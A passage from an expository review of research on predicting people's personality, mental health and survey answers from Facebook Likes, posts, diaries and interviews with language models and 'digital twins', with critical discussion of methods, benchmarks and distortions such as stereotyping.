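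A regression on tens of thousands of pages can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel dealt with this by compressing 55,000 Likes into 100 components and predicting from those, as *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) kept the individual pages but used a form of regression that sets many of the weights to zero.

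The study's 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from their Likes had an average correlation of 0.56 with the results, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. (A decade later, Park and colleagues' interview-based twins also reached 0.56 across people.) The computer needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member, and about 300 to match a husband or wife. The average volunteer had 227 Likes.

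This comparison favours the computer in two ways. The friends answered only ten questions about each volunteer, and short questionnaires are noisy. The regression was also trained on data from tens of thousands of people to predict from their Likes how they would describe themselves, whereas the friends gave their own view of the volunteer. A friend who knew that someone was less organised than they claimed would have been scored as less accurate for saying so.

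Youyou and colleagues also tested how well the five trait scores from the computer, the friends and the volunteers themselves predicted 13 other things about the volunteers. The computer's scores beat the friends' ratings on everything except life satisfaction. They beat the volunteers' self-ratings on substance use, field of study, number of Facebook friends and activity on Facebook, and did about as well as the self-ratings on political attitudes and the characteristics of people's social networks. The self-ratings did better on the other seven, which included life satisfaction and depression.

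Those four results are this work's best evidence that a computer can know people better than they know themselves, but they support a much weaker claim. The computer predicted substance use better than five questionnaire scores did, but the correct answers came from the volunteers' own reports, so they already knew what it was predicting. The number of friends and the level of activity come from the same platform as the Likes, and heavy Facebook users will tend to have more of all three. The computer's trait scores are also only weighted sums of Liked pages. If those pages include breweries and engineering societies, a score labelled "openness" can carry information about drinking or degree subjects that has little to do with openness.

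Most of the 13 outcomes were self-reported, and someone who answers one questionnaire gloomily will probably answer the next one gloomily too. This helps self-ratings predict the outcomes, so it is notable that the computer predicted any of them more accurately.

### Scoring text without training

The Likes method needs thousands of questionnaires before it can score anyone. A large language model can score a text without anyone marking the relevant clues, because its general training included a lot of writing about people. Researchers call this zero-shot scoring because the model gets the text and an instruction but no examples of other people's texts and scores.

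Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 Facebook users. They gave the models each user's 200 most recent status updates in batches of 20, asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each personality trait, and averaged the ratings over all batches and three repetitions. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' questionnaires, with GPT-4 slightly ahead of GPT-3.5. This was fairly close to the 0.37 averaged by an earlier model trained specifically on the same kind of posts, but both were well below the 0.56 from Likes. Far fewer than 200 updates were enough for most of the accuracy.

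The two models also made systematic errors about sex differences. They rated women higher than men on every trait except neuroticism, but in the questionnaires women scored higher only on agreeableness and neuroticism. When Peters and Matz removed the sex differences from the models' ratings, the correlations hardly changed. The error therefore affects people's scores more than their ranking.

Newer models did no better on Facebook posts. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts from 1,214 Italians. Even after they averaged the ratings across both models, both years and ten repetitions, the correlations with self-report ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness.

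The questionnaire is part of the problem because it had only two questions per trait. People's answers to the two agreeableness questions were so weakly correlated that the usual formula gives a reliability of 0.32. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.24 for noise in the self-report alone gives 0.24 ÷ √0.32, or 0.42. This is probably too high, because the reliability formula tends to give values that are too low for very short scales that deliberately cover different sides of a trait.

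More puzzlingly, the two models' scores agreed with each other far more than with the person's self-reports. The correlations between the models ranged from 0.58 (neuroticism) to 0.83 (extraversion). Both models may have detected something real that a short questionnaire misses, such as how a person comes across to others, or they may share the same stereotypes about, say, people who use a lot of exclamation marks. Self-reports can't settle which explanation is right, and neither can the models' stated confidence. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT-4's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

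### Diaries and streams of thought

Language models infer personality better from people describing their day or saying whatever is on their mind than from status updates, which people write for an audience and often about football or the weather. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of spontaneous streams of thought from one group and daily video diaries from another. Seven commercial models predicted each person's answers to personality questions. The models varied, and the average of all seven agreed best with people's own answers. It agreed with them at least as well as friends and family typically do, or models built for the purpose.

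The scores also predicted outcomes beyond the questionnaire, including daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether people had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. The sample was small, with just over 160 people. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* opens by suggesting that AI may understand someone better than their close family and friends do, but later explains that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison uses levels of agreement found in other studies with different participants.

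A second study by much the same team gives a sense of the numbers, although it measured psychological problems instead of the Big Five. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, used the video diaries of 108 adults aged 18 to 40. Each day for two or three weeks, participants took about a minute to describe the most significant event of the day, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. The average participant recorded 15 diaries of 120 words, or about 1,800 words in all. Six models rated the transcripts from 0 to 100 on five kinds of problem:

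- negative affectivity, such as anxiety and low mood
- detachment from other people
- antagonism towards them
- disinhibition, or acting on impulse
- anankastia, a rigid and perfectionist kind of self-control

Across people, the models' average ratings correlated with daily self-reports at 0.42 on average, ranging from 0.32 to 0.61 depending on the problem. In reviews of earlier research, ratings by friends, relatives and clinicians correlate with self-reports at about 0.43 to 0.45. The models tracked a single person's day-to-day changes less well, with a correlation of 0.28. When Ringwald and colleagues compared the models' ratings with a standard questionnaire from the start of the study, the average correlation across people was also 0.28. Some of the agreement with the daily reports may therefore reflect how those weeks went rather than what the person is generally like.

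A few minutes of speech matching an acquaintance's judgment is an impressive result. It probably depends on asking the right question. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because the answers contained more information about the trait. Guided conversation with a chatbot likewise does better than existing text, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*

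### A less favourable benchmark

Longer and more personal material does not guarantee a good result. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) started with interviews of 555 American adults about stressful and emotional experiences, 518 of whom had usable scores on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words, more than the video diaries contained. Yet none of the four models' scores for the five traits correlated above 0.25 with self-report, and kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, never exceeded 0.11. The one model they reran gave nearly the same trait scores each time, but these were mostly wrong when judged against self-report. Asking models to reason step by step or giving them longer extracts helped little.

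The researchers had deleted common words from the transcripts using a standard list that includes "not", which can turn "not anxious" into "anxious". This might have weakened the results. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), gave GPT-5 mini the conversations in their original form, but the zero-shot correlations were no better. The table compares the follow-up's zero-shot correlations with those from two runs of GPT-4.1 mini after fine-tuning on other participants' interviews and scores.

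| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, run 1 | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The interviews seem to contain a lot of information about conscientiousness and agreeableness that models can use only after training, but the models may just be learning to recognise which group a participant belongs to. The participants came from five separate studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, survivors of injury or trauma, first-year students and members of the community. A transcript about burning buildings, for example, clearly comes from the firefighter study. If the groups differed in their average scores, a fine-tuned model could identify a speaker's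 group and predict its average, without telling its members apart. A simpler method in the same paper did slightly better after training on 82 people than on 414, as one might expect if it relied on an easy clue of this kind. Correlations calculated within each group would show whether this is the explanation.

Participants' questionnaire scores were also oddly low, averaging 2.74 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness, when adults usually rate themselves well above the midpoint on both. Zhu and colleagues report that the models overestimated these two traits in particular, but some of the error may be in the questionnaire scores. The models were also fairly small, so the poor zero-shot results may not hold for the best current models.

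A model can interpret a text accurately and still fail to predict the writer's questionnaire answers if the text doesn't match them. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict direct evaluations of what people had written, instead of the writers' ratings of their own personalities, the average correlation was 0.83. Much of the disagreement between models' predictions and self-ratings therefore seems to come from differences between what people write and how they rate themselves, which a better model would not remove.

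### When the person is the answer key

Scoring a model against self-report is circular because it treats the person's own answers as correct. If a man rates himself 2 out of 5 for irritability, but his wife, his colleagues and a week of recordings all suggest 4, a model would be marked two points wrong for answering 4 and fully correct for repeating his 2. The problem is worse when researchers instruct the model to answer as the person would, as both diary studies did, because this asks it to imitate the self-report.

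High agreement with self-report even limits how much a model could add to what the person already knows. Suppose a model's score and a self-rating each have a correlation of 0.4 with some outcome, such as how often colleagues complain about the person. The best combination of the two then has a correlation of

0.4 × √(2 ÷ (1 + c))

where c is the correlation between the model's score and the self-rating. If c is 0.42, as in the video diaries, the combination reaches 0.47. If c is 0.9, it reaches only 0.41, hardly better than the self-rating alone. A model that matched questionnaires almost perfectly would look excellent in most of these studies and would have next to nothing to tell the person.

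Showing that a model exceeds self-knowledge requires a criterion from outside the questionnaire, such as Vazire's laboratory tests. Peters and Matz, Marengo and colleagues, and both studies of the stress interviews scored their models only against self-report. Youyou and colleagues used outside outcomes, but most of these were also self-reports. Wright and colleagues showed that their models' scores predict daily behaviour and mental health. The University of Michigan says it is still unknown whether AI could outperform self-reports in predicting major outcomes such as relationships, education or career success.

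Ringwald and colleagues' study comes closest to a fair comparison between the models and the participants' self-reports, because doctoral trainees in clinical psychology had interviewed the participants before the diaries began. An interviewer still depends on what people disclose, but can ask follow-up questions and form an independent judgment. The models' ratings correlated with the interviewers' at 0.54 for negative affectivity, 0.32 for disinhibition and 0.28 for detachment. For antagonism and anankastia the correlations were below 0.15, and the participants' daily self-reports did no better on those two. Overall, the models' ratings and the self-reports were related to the interview results in much the same way, so by this standard the models were about as accurate as the participants.

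Anankastia was the main exception. Self-reports were unrelated to anything in the interviews, while the models' ratings correlated at 0.30 with symptoms of anxiety and depression. The models might have detected a problem that people don't recognise in themselves, but with 108 participants and dozens of correlations, the result could also be chance. For antagonism, by contrast, participants' own ratings captured more immoral and impulsive behaviour than the models' ratings did. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't bring up such things when talking about their day but will admit to them when asked.

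## Simulating a person's answers to survey questions

Diaries and status updates rarely reveal what someone thinks about the death penalty or how far they trust banks. To predict opinions like these, researchers usually interview people or survey them on many topics, then have a language model answer new questions as each person would. They test these simulations, called digital twins, mainly on current opinions, facts about people's lives and self-rated traits. The human standard for comparison is retest agreement, or how closely people match their own earlier answers, which measures consistency rather than self-knowledge. The most detailed evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who built twins of 1,052 US adults.

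### From interview to prediction

Each participant first had a voice interview of about two hours with an AI. It asked 99 scripted questions, starting with the person's life story and moving on to family, work, health, money, religion and politics. After each answer, GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up. If someone said they had loved nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, it might ask about their favourite trails. The average participant answered 82 follow-up questions and spoke about 6,500 words. Sociologists had written the script for an earlier study, the American Voices Project, so it wasn't tailored to the questions the twins would answer.

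Participants then completed the GSS and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. As a retest, they repeated everything except the interview two weeks later.

The researchers then removed test questions already asked in the interview, such as whether the participant's mother had worked, which left 150 of the 177 multiple-choice GSS questions. Had they kept the removed questions, the interview-based twins would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

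Overlap is harder to remove when the record is itself a survey. The model never received the answer it was predicting, and for the Big Five it received no answers about the trait in question. For the GSS, however, it received answers to closely related questions. For example, when predicting whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, it had their view of sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. In an earlier test with GPT-4o on 100 participants, withholding the whole block of related questions lowered the survey-based twins' accuracy from 64% to 60%. Demographic twins using GPT-4o scored 56% in the full sample, so related questions may account for about half of the survey's gain over demographics.

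The researchers give Claude Opus 5.5 a single prompt containing the participant's record, an instruction to answer exactly as this person would, and up to four questions with their answer options. The model chooses an option for each question, and the researchers compare its choices with the participant's own. Giving the model more time to reason made almost no difference. In a trial on 64 participants, accuracy stayed between 72.3% and 72.4% at every reasoning setting.

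### What each kind of record adds

The table compares twins built from five kinds of record. It shows the share of exactly correct answers for the GSS, the profile correlation and average error on a five-point scale for the Big Five, and the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 for the games.

| Record | GSS | Big Five correlation | Big Five error | Games error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common or average answer) | 59.3% | – | 0.65 | 0.28 |
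| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The five demographic facts were age, gender, race, political party and ideology. Together they improved on guessing the most common answer by only about one point, even though party and ideology might be expected to reveal a good deal about someone's opinions. The self-description, a short paragraph in which participants introduced themselves as they would to a stranger, helped no more. People introducing themselves this way tend to mention their home town, family and hobbies, which reveal little about their views on issues such as gun permits.

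The interview and the survey were almost equally useful for predicting GSS answers overall, but they helped with different questions. Interview-based twins were 4.4 points more accurate on facts and behaviour, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work. Survey-based twins were more accurate on political and moral attitudes, probably because the survey included other attitude questions. In every section of the GSS, twins with both records were more accurate than twins with only one.

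The Big Five correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.95 on retest, is a profile correlation, which a model can raise by knowing what most people are like. On the 44 individual items, the twins with both records matched the participants' answers exactly 47% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 57% of the time. Kappa was 0.25 for the twins and 0.41 for the participants, a ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.65 for social and moral attitudes and 0.73 for political ones.

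Interview-based and survey-based twins were equally good at predicting which of a person's traits were high and which were low. But the interview-based twins made larger errors because they exaggerated the differences between a person's traits and misjudged the overall level of the person's answers. One likely reason is that earlier questionnaire answers show whether someone tends to tick 3 or 5, which a conversation doesn't reveal.

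These results may also slightly overstate accuracy, because the main analysis covers only the 72% of people who returned for the second wave after finishing the first. When Park and colleagues built twins of 415 people who hadn't returned, GSS accuracy was about four points lower. The dropouts had also failed more of the comprehension checks in the economic games, so some may have answered less carefully. The interview and survey improved accuracy over demographics by almost the same amount in both groups, about 12 points.

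### Retrieval and inference

A twin can retrieve an answer from the record or infer it from something else there. It can retrieve the answer to a question about whether someone has a job if they said earlier, when asked about their health, that they are too disabled to work. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, the twin can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work, since most full-time students have no regular job.

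Whether a model retrieves or infers an answer matters for claims about self-knowledge. Retrieval only repeats what the person has already said. Inference goes beyond that, but it relies on what is typical of people in the same situation, so it will be wrong about exceptions, such as a student who works in a bar at weekends.

Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 200 participants' interview transcripts with the 150 GSS questions to see how often the interviews stated or implied the answers. The average interview stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and implied the answer to another 31%. Interviews stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about politics and voting.

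Some of the inferences were close to deductions. For example, a participant who had been on disability benefits for 17 years almost certainly had no supervisor. Other inferences were much weaker. The model labelled one participant's view of the death penalty as implied by the remark "I am very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations". This is a reasonable guess, but the model would make the same guess for any other liberal.

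Neither process fully explains why interviews make the twins more accurate. On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview-based twins were still five points more accurate than the demographic ones. In an earlier analysis of the GPT-4o twins, the researchers removed the 80 questions that interviews were most likely to answer directly, and the interview-based twins still had a normalised accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the demographic twins. The model may be combining many clues that are each too weak to justify a prediction, but nobody has shown this.

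### How much information the model needs

Most of the interview added little accuracy. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each one, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, GSS accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. That was still about three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over predictions from demographics.

The participants' way of speaking mattered even less. Twins built from bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but dropped most of the original wording, scored 68.7%. But the facts have to be specific. The researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers representing its general meaning and gave these to a conventional statistical model. It scored 61.6%, no better than the same kind of model given five demographic facts.

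The relevance of the information about a person seems to matter more than its length. In experiments on Big Five questionnaires, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* found that information closely related to the traits worked nearly as well as everything available about the person, and occasionally better. So a long interview about someone's taste in clothes would probably do little to predict their exercise habits, an example Park and colleagues use to warn against collecting such records without a clear purpose.

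### Learning from other people's answers

A twin's model has general information about people from its training, but it doesn't have the other participants' answers to the question it is predicting. To measure what those answers would add, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, on the records and answers of four-fifths of the participants. They tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated the training and testing until they had predictions for everyone.

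Fine-tuning raised the model's GSS accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, which is 2.4 points higher than that of Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, without such training. The personal records were essential, because a version trained with only demographic facts reached 62.2%. Accuracy rose most on questions with ordered options, from 57.6% to 65.8%, compared with a rise from 82.5% to 86.1% on yes-or-no questions. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned how people use answer scales, such as how many of those who distrust Congress choose "hardly any" confidence over "only some".

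Decision trees, a much older technique, were also competitive. They sort people by a series of simple splits, such as whether they attend church weekly and then whether they own a gun. The trees predicted 72.6% of GSS answers from a person's demographics and other survey answers, after training on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. This is almost exactly the accuracy of the twins with both records, and 3.3 points better than the twins with only the survey. The trees scored 69.8% when trained on 200 people's answers.

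For an established survey question, a conventional statistical model fitted to a few hundred answers does about as well as the language model. The language model's main advantage is therefore that it can predict answers to questions that nobody has asked before.

### Where the record did not help

In the economic games, participants decided how much of a small sum to keep, share or risk. In the dictator game, for example, they divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In the public goods game, each of four players had $4 and could put any amount of it into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally among the four.

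None of the records made the twins more accurate here. Twins with both the interview and the survey had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for the demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People weren't very consistent, making exactly the same choice only about half the time on the retest. But their own retest error was still clearly lower, at 0.21, so the twins had missed something stable about them.

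One reason is that nobody in the interview transcripts said how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

Without useful information, the twins mostly stayed near the model's default behaviour. With no information about the person, Claude Opus 5.5 contributed half its money to the common pot. The full twins contributed 56% on average, while real participants contributed 74%. The records clearly changed the average only in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate. The demographic twins cooperated 98% of the time and the full twins 70%, much closer to the participants' 64%. But the full twins were hardly any better at predicting which participants would cooperate.

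Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24 by making the model give nearly everyone the same answer. Guessing one value for everyone can produce a lower average error than guessing the mean, if that value is closer to the median. The improvement shows that the model had learned what people usually do in these games, but it is almost no evidence that the model could predict what a particular person would do.

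### Eight distortions

Twins can be fairly accurate about individuals and still misrepresent them as a group. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions. The table shows how much of each distortion in the demographic twins disappeared when the model also had the interview and survey, and how much disappeared with the fine-tuned model.

| Distortion | Demographic twins | Full twins | Participants | Removed | Removed with fine-tuning |
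|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% | 64% |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% | 67% |
| Distance between answer distributions (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% | 62% |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% | 71% |
| Variation explained by a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% | 77% |
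| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% | 76% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% | 100% |
| Excess rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% | −7% |

The median reduction was 53.5% for the full twins and 69% for the fine-tuned model.

The three correlation measures in the middle of the table reveal the most about individuals. They show that the twins' opinions are more consistent with one another than real people's are. Real people hold unexpected combinations of views. For example, one participant was a Republican who supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. A model that relies too heavily on party or ideology will mispredict the views of such people, for whom a personal prediction would be most informative.

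Any method that makes a single best guess for each person will distort the answers somewhat, because best guesses vary less than real answers. The spread of the decision trees' predictions was 0.85 times that of the participants' answers, about the same as the full twins' 0.87. But correlations between questions were 1.45 times as strong in the trees' predictions as in the participants' answers, and 1.74 times as strong in the full twins'. The language model therefore seems to add some false consistency beyond what best guesses produce.

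A more direct test of whether the twins captured the individual compared their answers with the person's and with those of a generic simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic twins agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. The full twins agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Twins based on the interview alone were still slightly closer to the demographic stereotype than to the person, agreeing with the demographic twins 72% of the time and with the person 69% of the time.

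Twins can greatly exaggerate experimental effects. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either deliberately or by accident. They then chose a task, such as giving their opinion on how much to blame and punish the employee. Believing that the switch was deliberate changed participants' choices by 0.41 standard deviations, the full twins' by 0.81 and the demographic twins' by 2.52. A researcher who used interview-based twins to plan the four experiments with clear effects would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition, when the real effects required 21 to 145.

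The fine-tuned model's 100% figure for this distortion is misleading. It is a median over five experiments, and the model had trained on other participants' responses to all five. The model predicted twice the real effect in the nursing-home experiment and no effect in another.

"Excess rationality" is also a questionable name for the last distortion. The measure is how much further the twins' choices go, on average, than the participants' in the direction that would earn the most money. The full twins scored 0.043, and about 0.036 of that comes from the public goods game, where contributing less is more profitable. In the trust game, players could send money to a partner, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. Each dollar sent brought back about $1.41 on average, so the most profitable choice was to send everything. The twins sent 52% and the participants 68%,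 which makes the twins less rational than people in this game. The twins' tendency to stay close to the model's default explains both results better than rationality does.

### Twins from other data

Olivier Toubia and colleagues created Twin-2K-500, another widely used set of twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) write in *Synthetic Personalities* that 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four waves. Over half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biased judgment and willingness to buy products at different prices. The original twins predicted participants' answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers when asked again.

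This is similar to Park and colleagues' 72.8% and 92%, but the tests cover different things. The Twin-2K-500 figure mainly measures how well twins predict people's answers to judgment problems, such as whether they would refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* repeated 17 of these tasks with six other models and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Yet most of the correlations across people between the twins' answers and the real ones were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random answers. A twin can therefore reach nearly 90% of human consistency on these tasks while barely distinguishing one person from another.

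Both projects collected data specifically to build twins, which is expensive. Companies would rather use the surveys and customer records they already have, and investors are funding the idea. Simile, a company co-founded by three members of Park's team, raised $100 million in February 2026. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether existing data would be enough, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984 and was never intended for this purpose. From the 2023 wave, they gave three small downloadable models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and had them predict 183 others.

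The best combination of model and method scored 78.8%. This score can't be compared directly with those of the other two projects, because it includes partial credit for near misses on any ordered or numerical scale. Comparing scores with a baseline is more informative. One of the models, Qwen 3, scored between 65% and 66% with no information about the person, 70.6% with 38 basic facts, and 76.2% with all 766 answers.

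More data helped much more with telling people apart than with accuracy. On average, going from the basic facts to the full record raised accuracy by 5.2 points and the correlation across people by 0.22. The best correlation was 0.59. Most of the gain came from the middle of the record, and the last quarter of the answers added almost nothing to the correlation. Choosing questions at random worked just as well as choosing those on which people differ most, which Kinzinger and Hartmann had expected to be the most useful.

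They also found that the original questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary of them, by margins ranging from less than one point for Qwen 3 to almost ten for Ministral 3. In Park and colleagues' study, using summaries reduced accuracy by less than a point. A stronger model may be better at using a summary, or it may be easier to condense a conversation than hundreds of separate survey answers without losing something important.

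A correlation of 0.59 is far higher than most for Twin-2K-500, but the German test was probably easier. The researchers split the questions at random after removing near-duplicates, so when a question about someone's job was withheld, the prompt might still have included a dozen related answers. Only about 4% of the withheld questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Most concerned circumstances such as work, housing, income and migration, which are also what Park and colleagues' interviews revealed best. The German twins therefore show that ordinary survey data can support good inferences about people's circumstances, but provide little evidence about inferring their opinions.

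## Predicting a person's answers in unfamiliar situations

Suppose two people each rate their support for surveillance cameras in their neighbourhood at 6 out of 10. One thinks mainly about crime, while the other also worries about who will see the footage. If the city promises to delete all footage after two days, the second person's support might rise to 8 while the first person's stays at 6. A model given only the two ratings has to predict the same answer for both. To get both right, it needs information about how much each person cares about safety and privacy, and it has to treat the promise as affecting only privacy.

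Using what is known about a person to predict their answers to a new kind of question is a form of transfer. It is harder than predicting a missing survey answer from the person's other answers on the same survey, and it matters more for most uses of digital twins. The claim that AI could know people better than they know themselves also depends on transfer, because people most want advice about decisions they haven't faced before. The main tests of transfer cover opinions, judgments and hypothetical choices. When these tests include a human standard, they use retest agreement, which is how consistently people give the same answers when asked again.

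### From one topic to another

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer on three topics: healthcare, surveillance and zoning (rules about what can be built where). More than 120 people took part, and 54 passed the quality checks. They filled in questionnaires about their views and explained their reasoning to a chatbot, which asked 8 to 20 questions per topic.

The models then predicted these people's answers to 1,742 questions. Of these, 356 were about current beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would make the person more or less favourable to cameras. The other 1,386 introduced a new condition, such as a two-day limit on storing footage, and asked for the person's new level of support and how much reasons like privacy would matter to them. Scoring for this second group was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point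 scale or one point on a five-point scale. A guess of 3 out of 5 was therefore wrong only when the person chose 1 or 5.

| Prediction | Current beliefs | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with the person's answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
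| Best system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

For current beliefs, the best system repeated the most relevant interview answers in the prompt. It closed about 62% of the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the rate at which people gave the same answers on a retest. For new conditions, the best system was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which closed only about 38% of the equivalent gap. Both percentages are rough because only 13 people's retests were usable. None of the models is newer than 2025.

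In the GPT-4o rows, an interview on one topic helped little with predicting a person's views on another. Given someone's interview about surveillance, for example, GPT-4o predicted their current beliefs about zoning or healthcare no better than it did from demographics alone. On new conditions it gained about five points, compared with 23 from an interview on the topic being predicted. Someone else's interview on that topic didn't help either, with an accuracy of 39.3% on new conditions, so the 23-point gain came from what the person had said about the topic rather than from general information about it.

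Li and colleagues conclude that models match associations within a topic instead of learning how a person reasons. But someone's views on cameras may reveal very little about their views on apartment buildings, in which case a human who read the interview closely would also fail to predict them. Giving the same interviews to human readers would help distinguish between these explanations.

The models were much better at predicting the direction of a change of opinion than whether one would occur. On healthcare, GPT-4o was 89% accurate about direction but only 49% accurate about whether the person's opinion would change, because it predicted no change too often. This weakness is hard to see in the overall score for direction, 77%, which equals an average of the two figures with the first weighted 70% and the second 30%.

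Common sense may be enough to predict which way an opinion will shift, since hardly anyone would like cameras less because the footage is deleted sooner. Predicting whether a promise to delete it sooner would change a particular person's mind requires knowing how they weigh privacy against everything else. Giving a model the whole interview instead of five answers raised its accuracy on current beliefs by about five points, though with wide uncertainty, but changed its accuracy on new conditions by no more than one point.

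The participants never experienced the new conditions. They predicted how their opinions would change, so the "correct" answers were their own predictions, and some were probably wrong. Someone who expects a two-day limit to reassure them might be just as worried once the cameras are up. The study measures how well models predict what people expect of themselves, so it can't show whether models or people are better at predicting how those people's opinions would actually change.

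### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues ran a much larger test, inviting participants in the Twin-2K-500 dataset back for new studies. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them completed at least one of 19 studies on subjects such as luxury goods, hiring, privacy, misinformation and creativity. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely people were to share a headline or apply for a job. The researchers registered the outcomes and the main scores in advance, but looked for patterns in the twins' errors only afterwards.

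The twins used GPT-4.1 and each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy in the table is the closeness measure.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record's advantage over demographics was statistically significant for correlation but not for accuracy. The correlation of 0.197 is still small, corresponding to about 4% of the variation between people. It may also slightly overstate how well the twins told people apart, because some participants saw different versions of a question. The model with no personal information reached 0.080 only by responding to those differences in wording.

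In the study on online advertising, for example, the twins ranked advertising practices from least to most intrusive much as people did. But how violated a particular person felt was almost unrelated to their twin's answer.

Changing the set-up made little difference. Setting the model to give its most likely answer, instead of a somewhat random one, raised the correlation to 0.232, the highest of any version. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the original survey did no better. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well, so the record's length was not the reason the twins failed.

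### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions. The most basic is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins were too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Nearly all the twins, for example, gave high school as their father's highest level of education.

The researchers also found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the real people (0.252). This is a harsh test because people's answers contain random error. If that error is larger than the real differences between people, even a perfect model of everyone's stable views would be closer to the average answer than to the answers people gave.

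The second distortion is stereotyping. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to want the government to regulate fees and surcharges, but the difference was larger among their twins. On average, the full twins' answers were closer to the demographic twins' answers than to the real people's.

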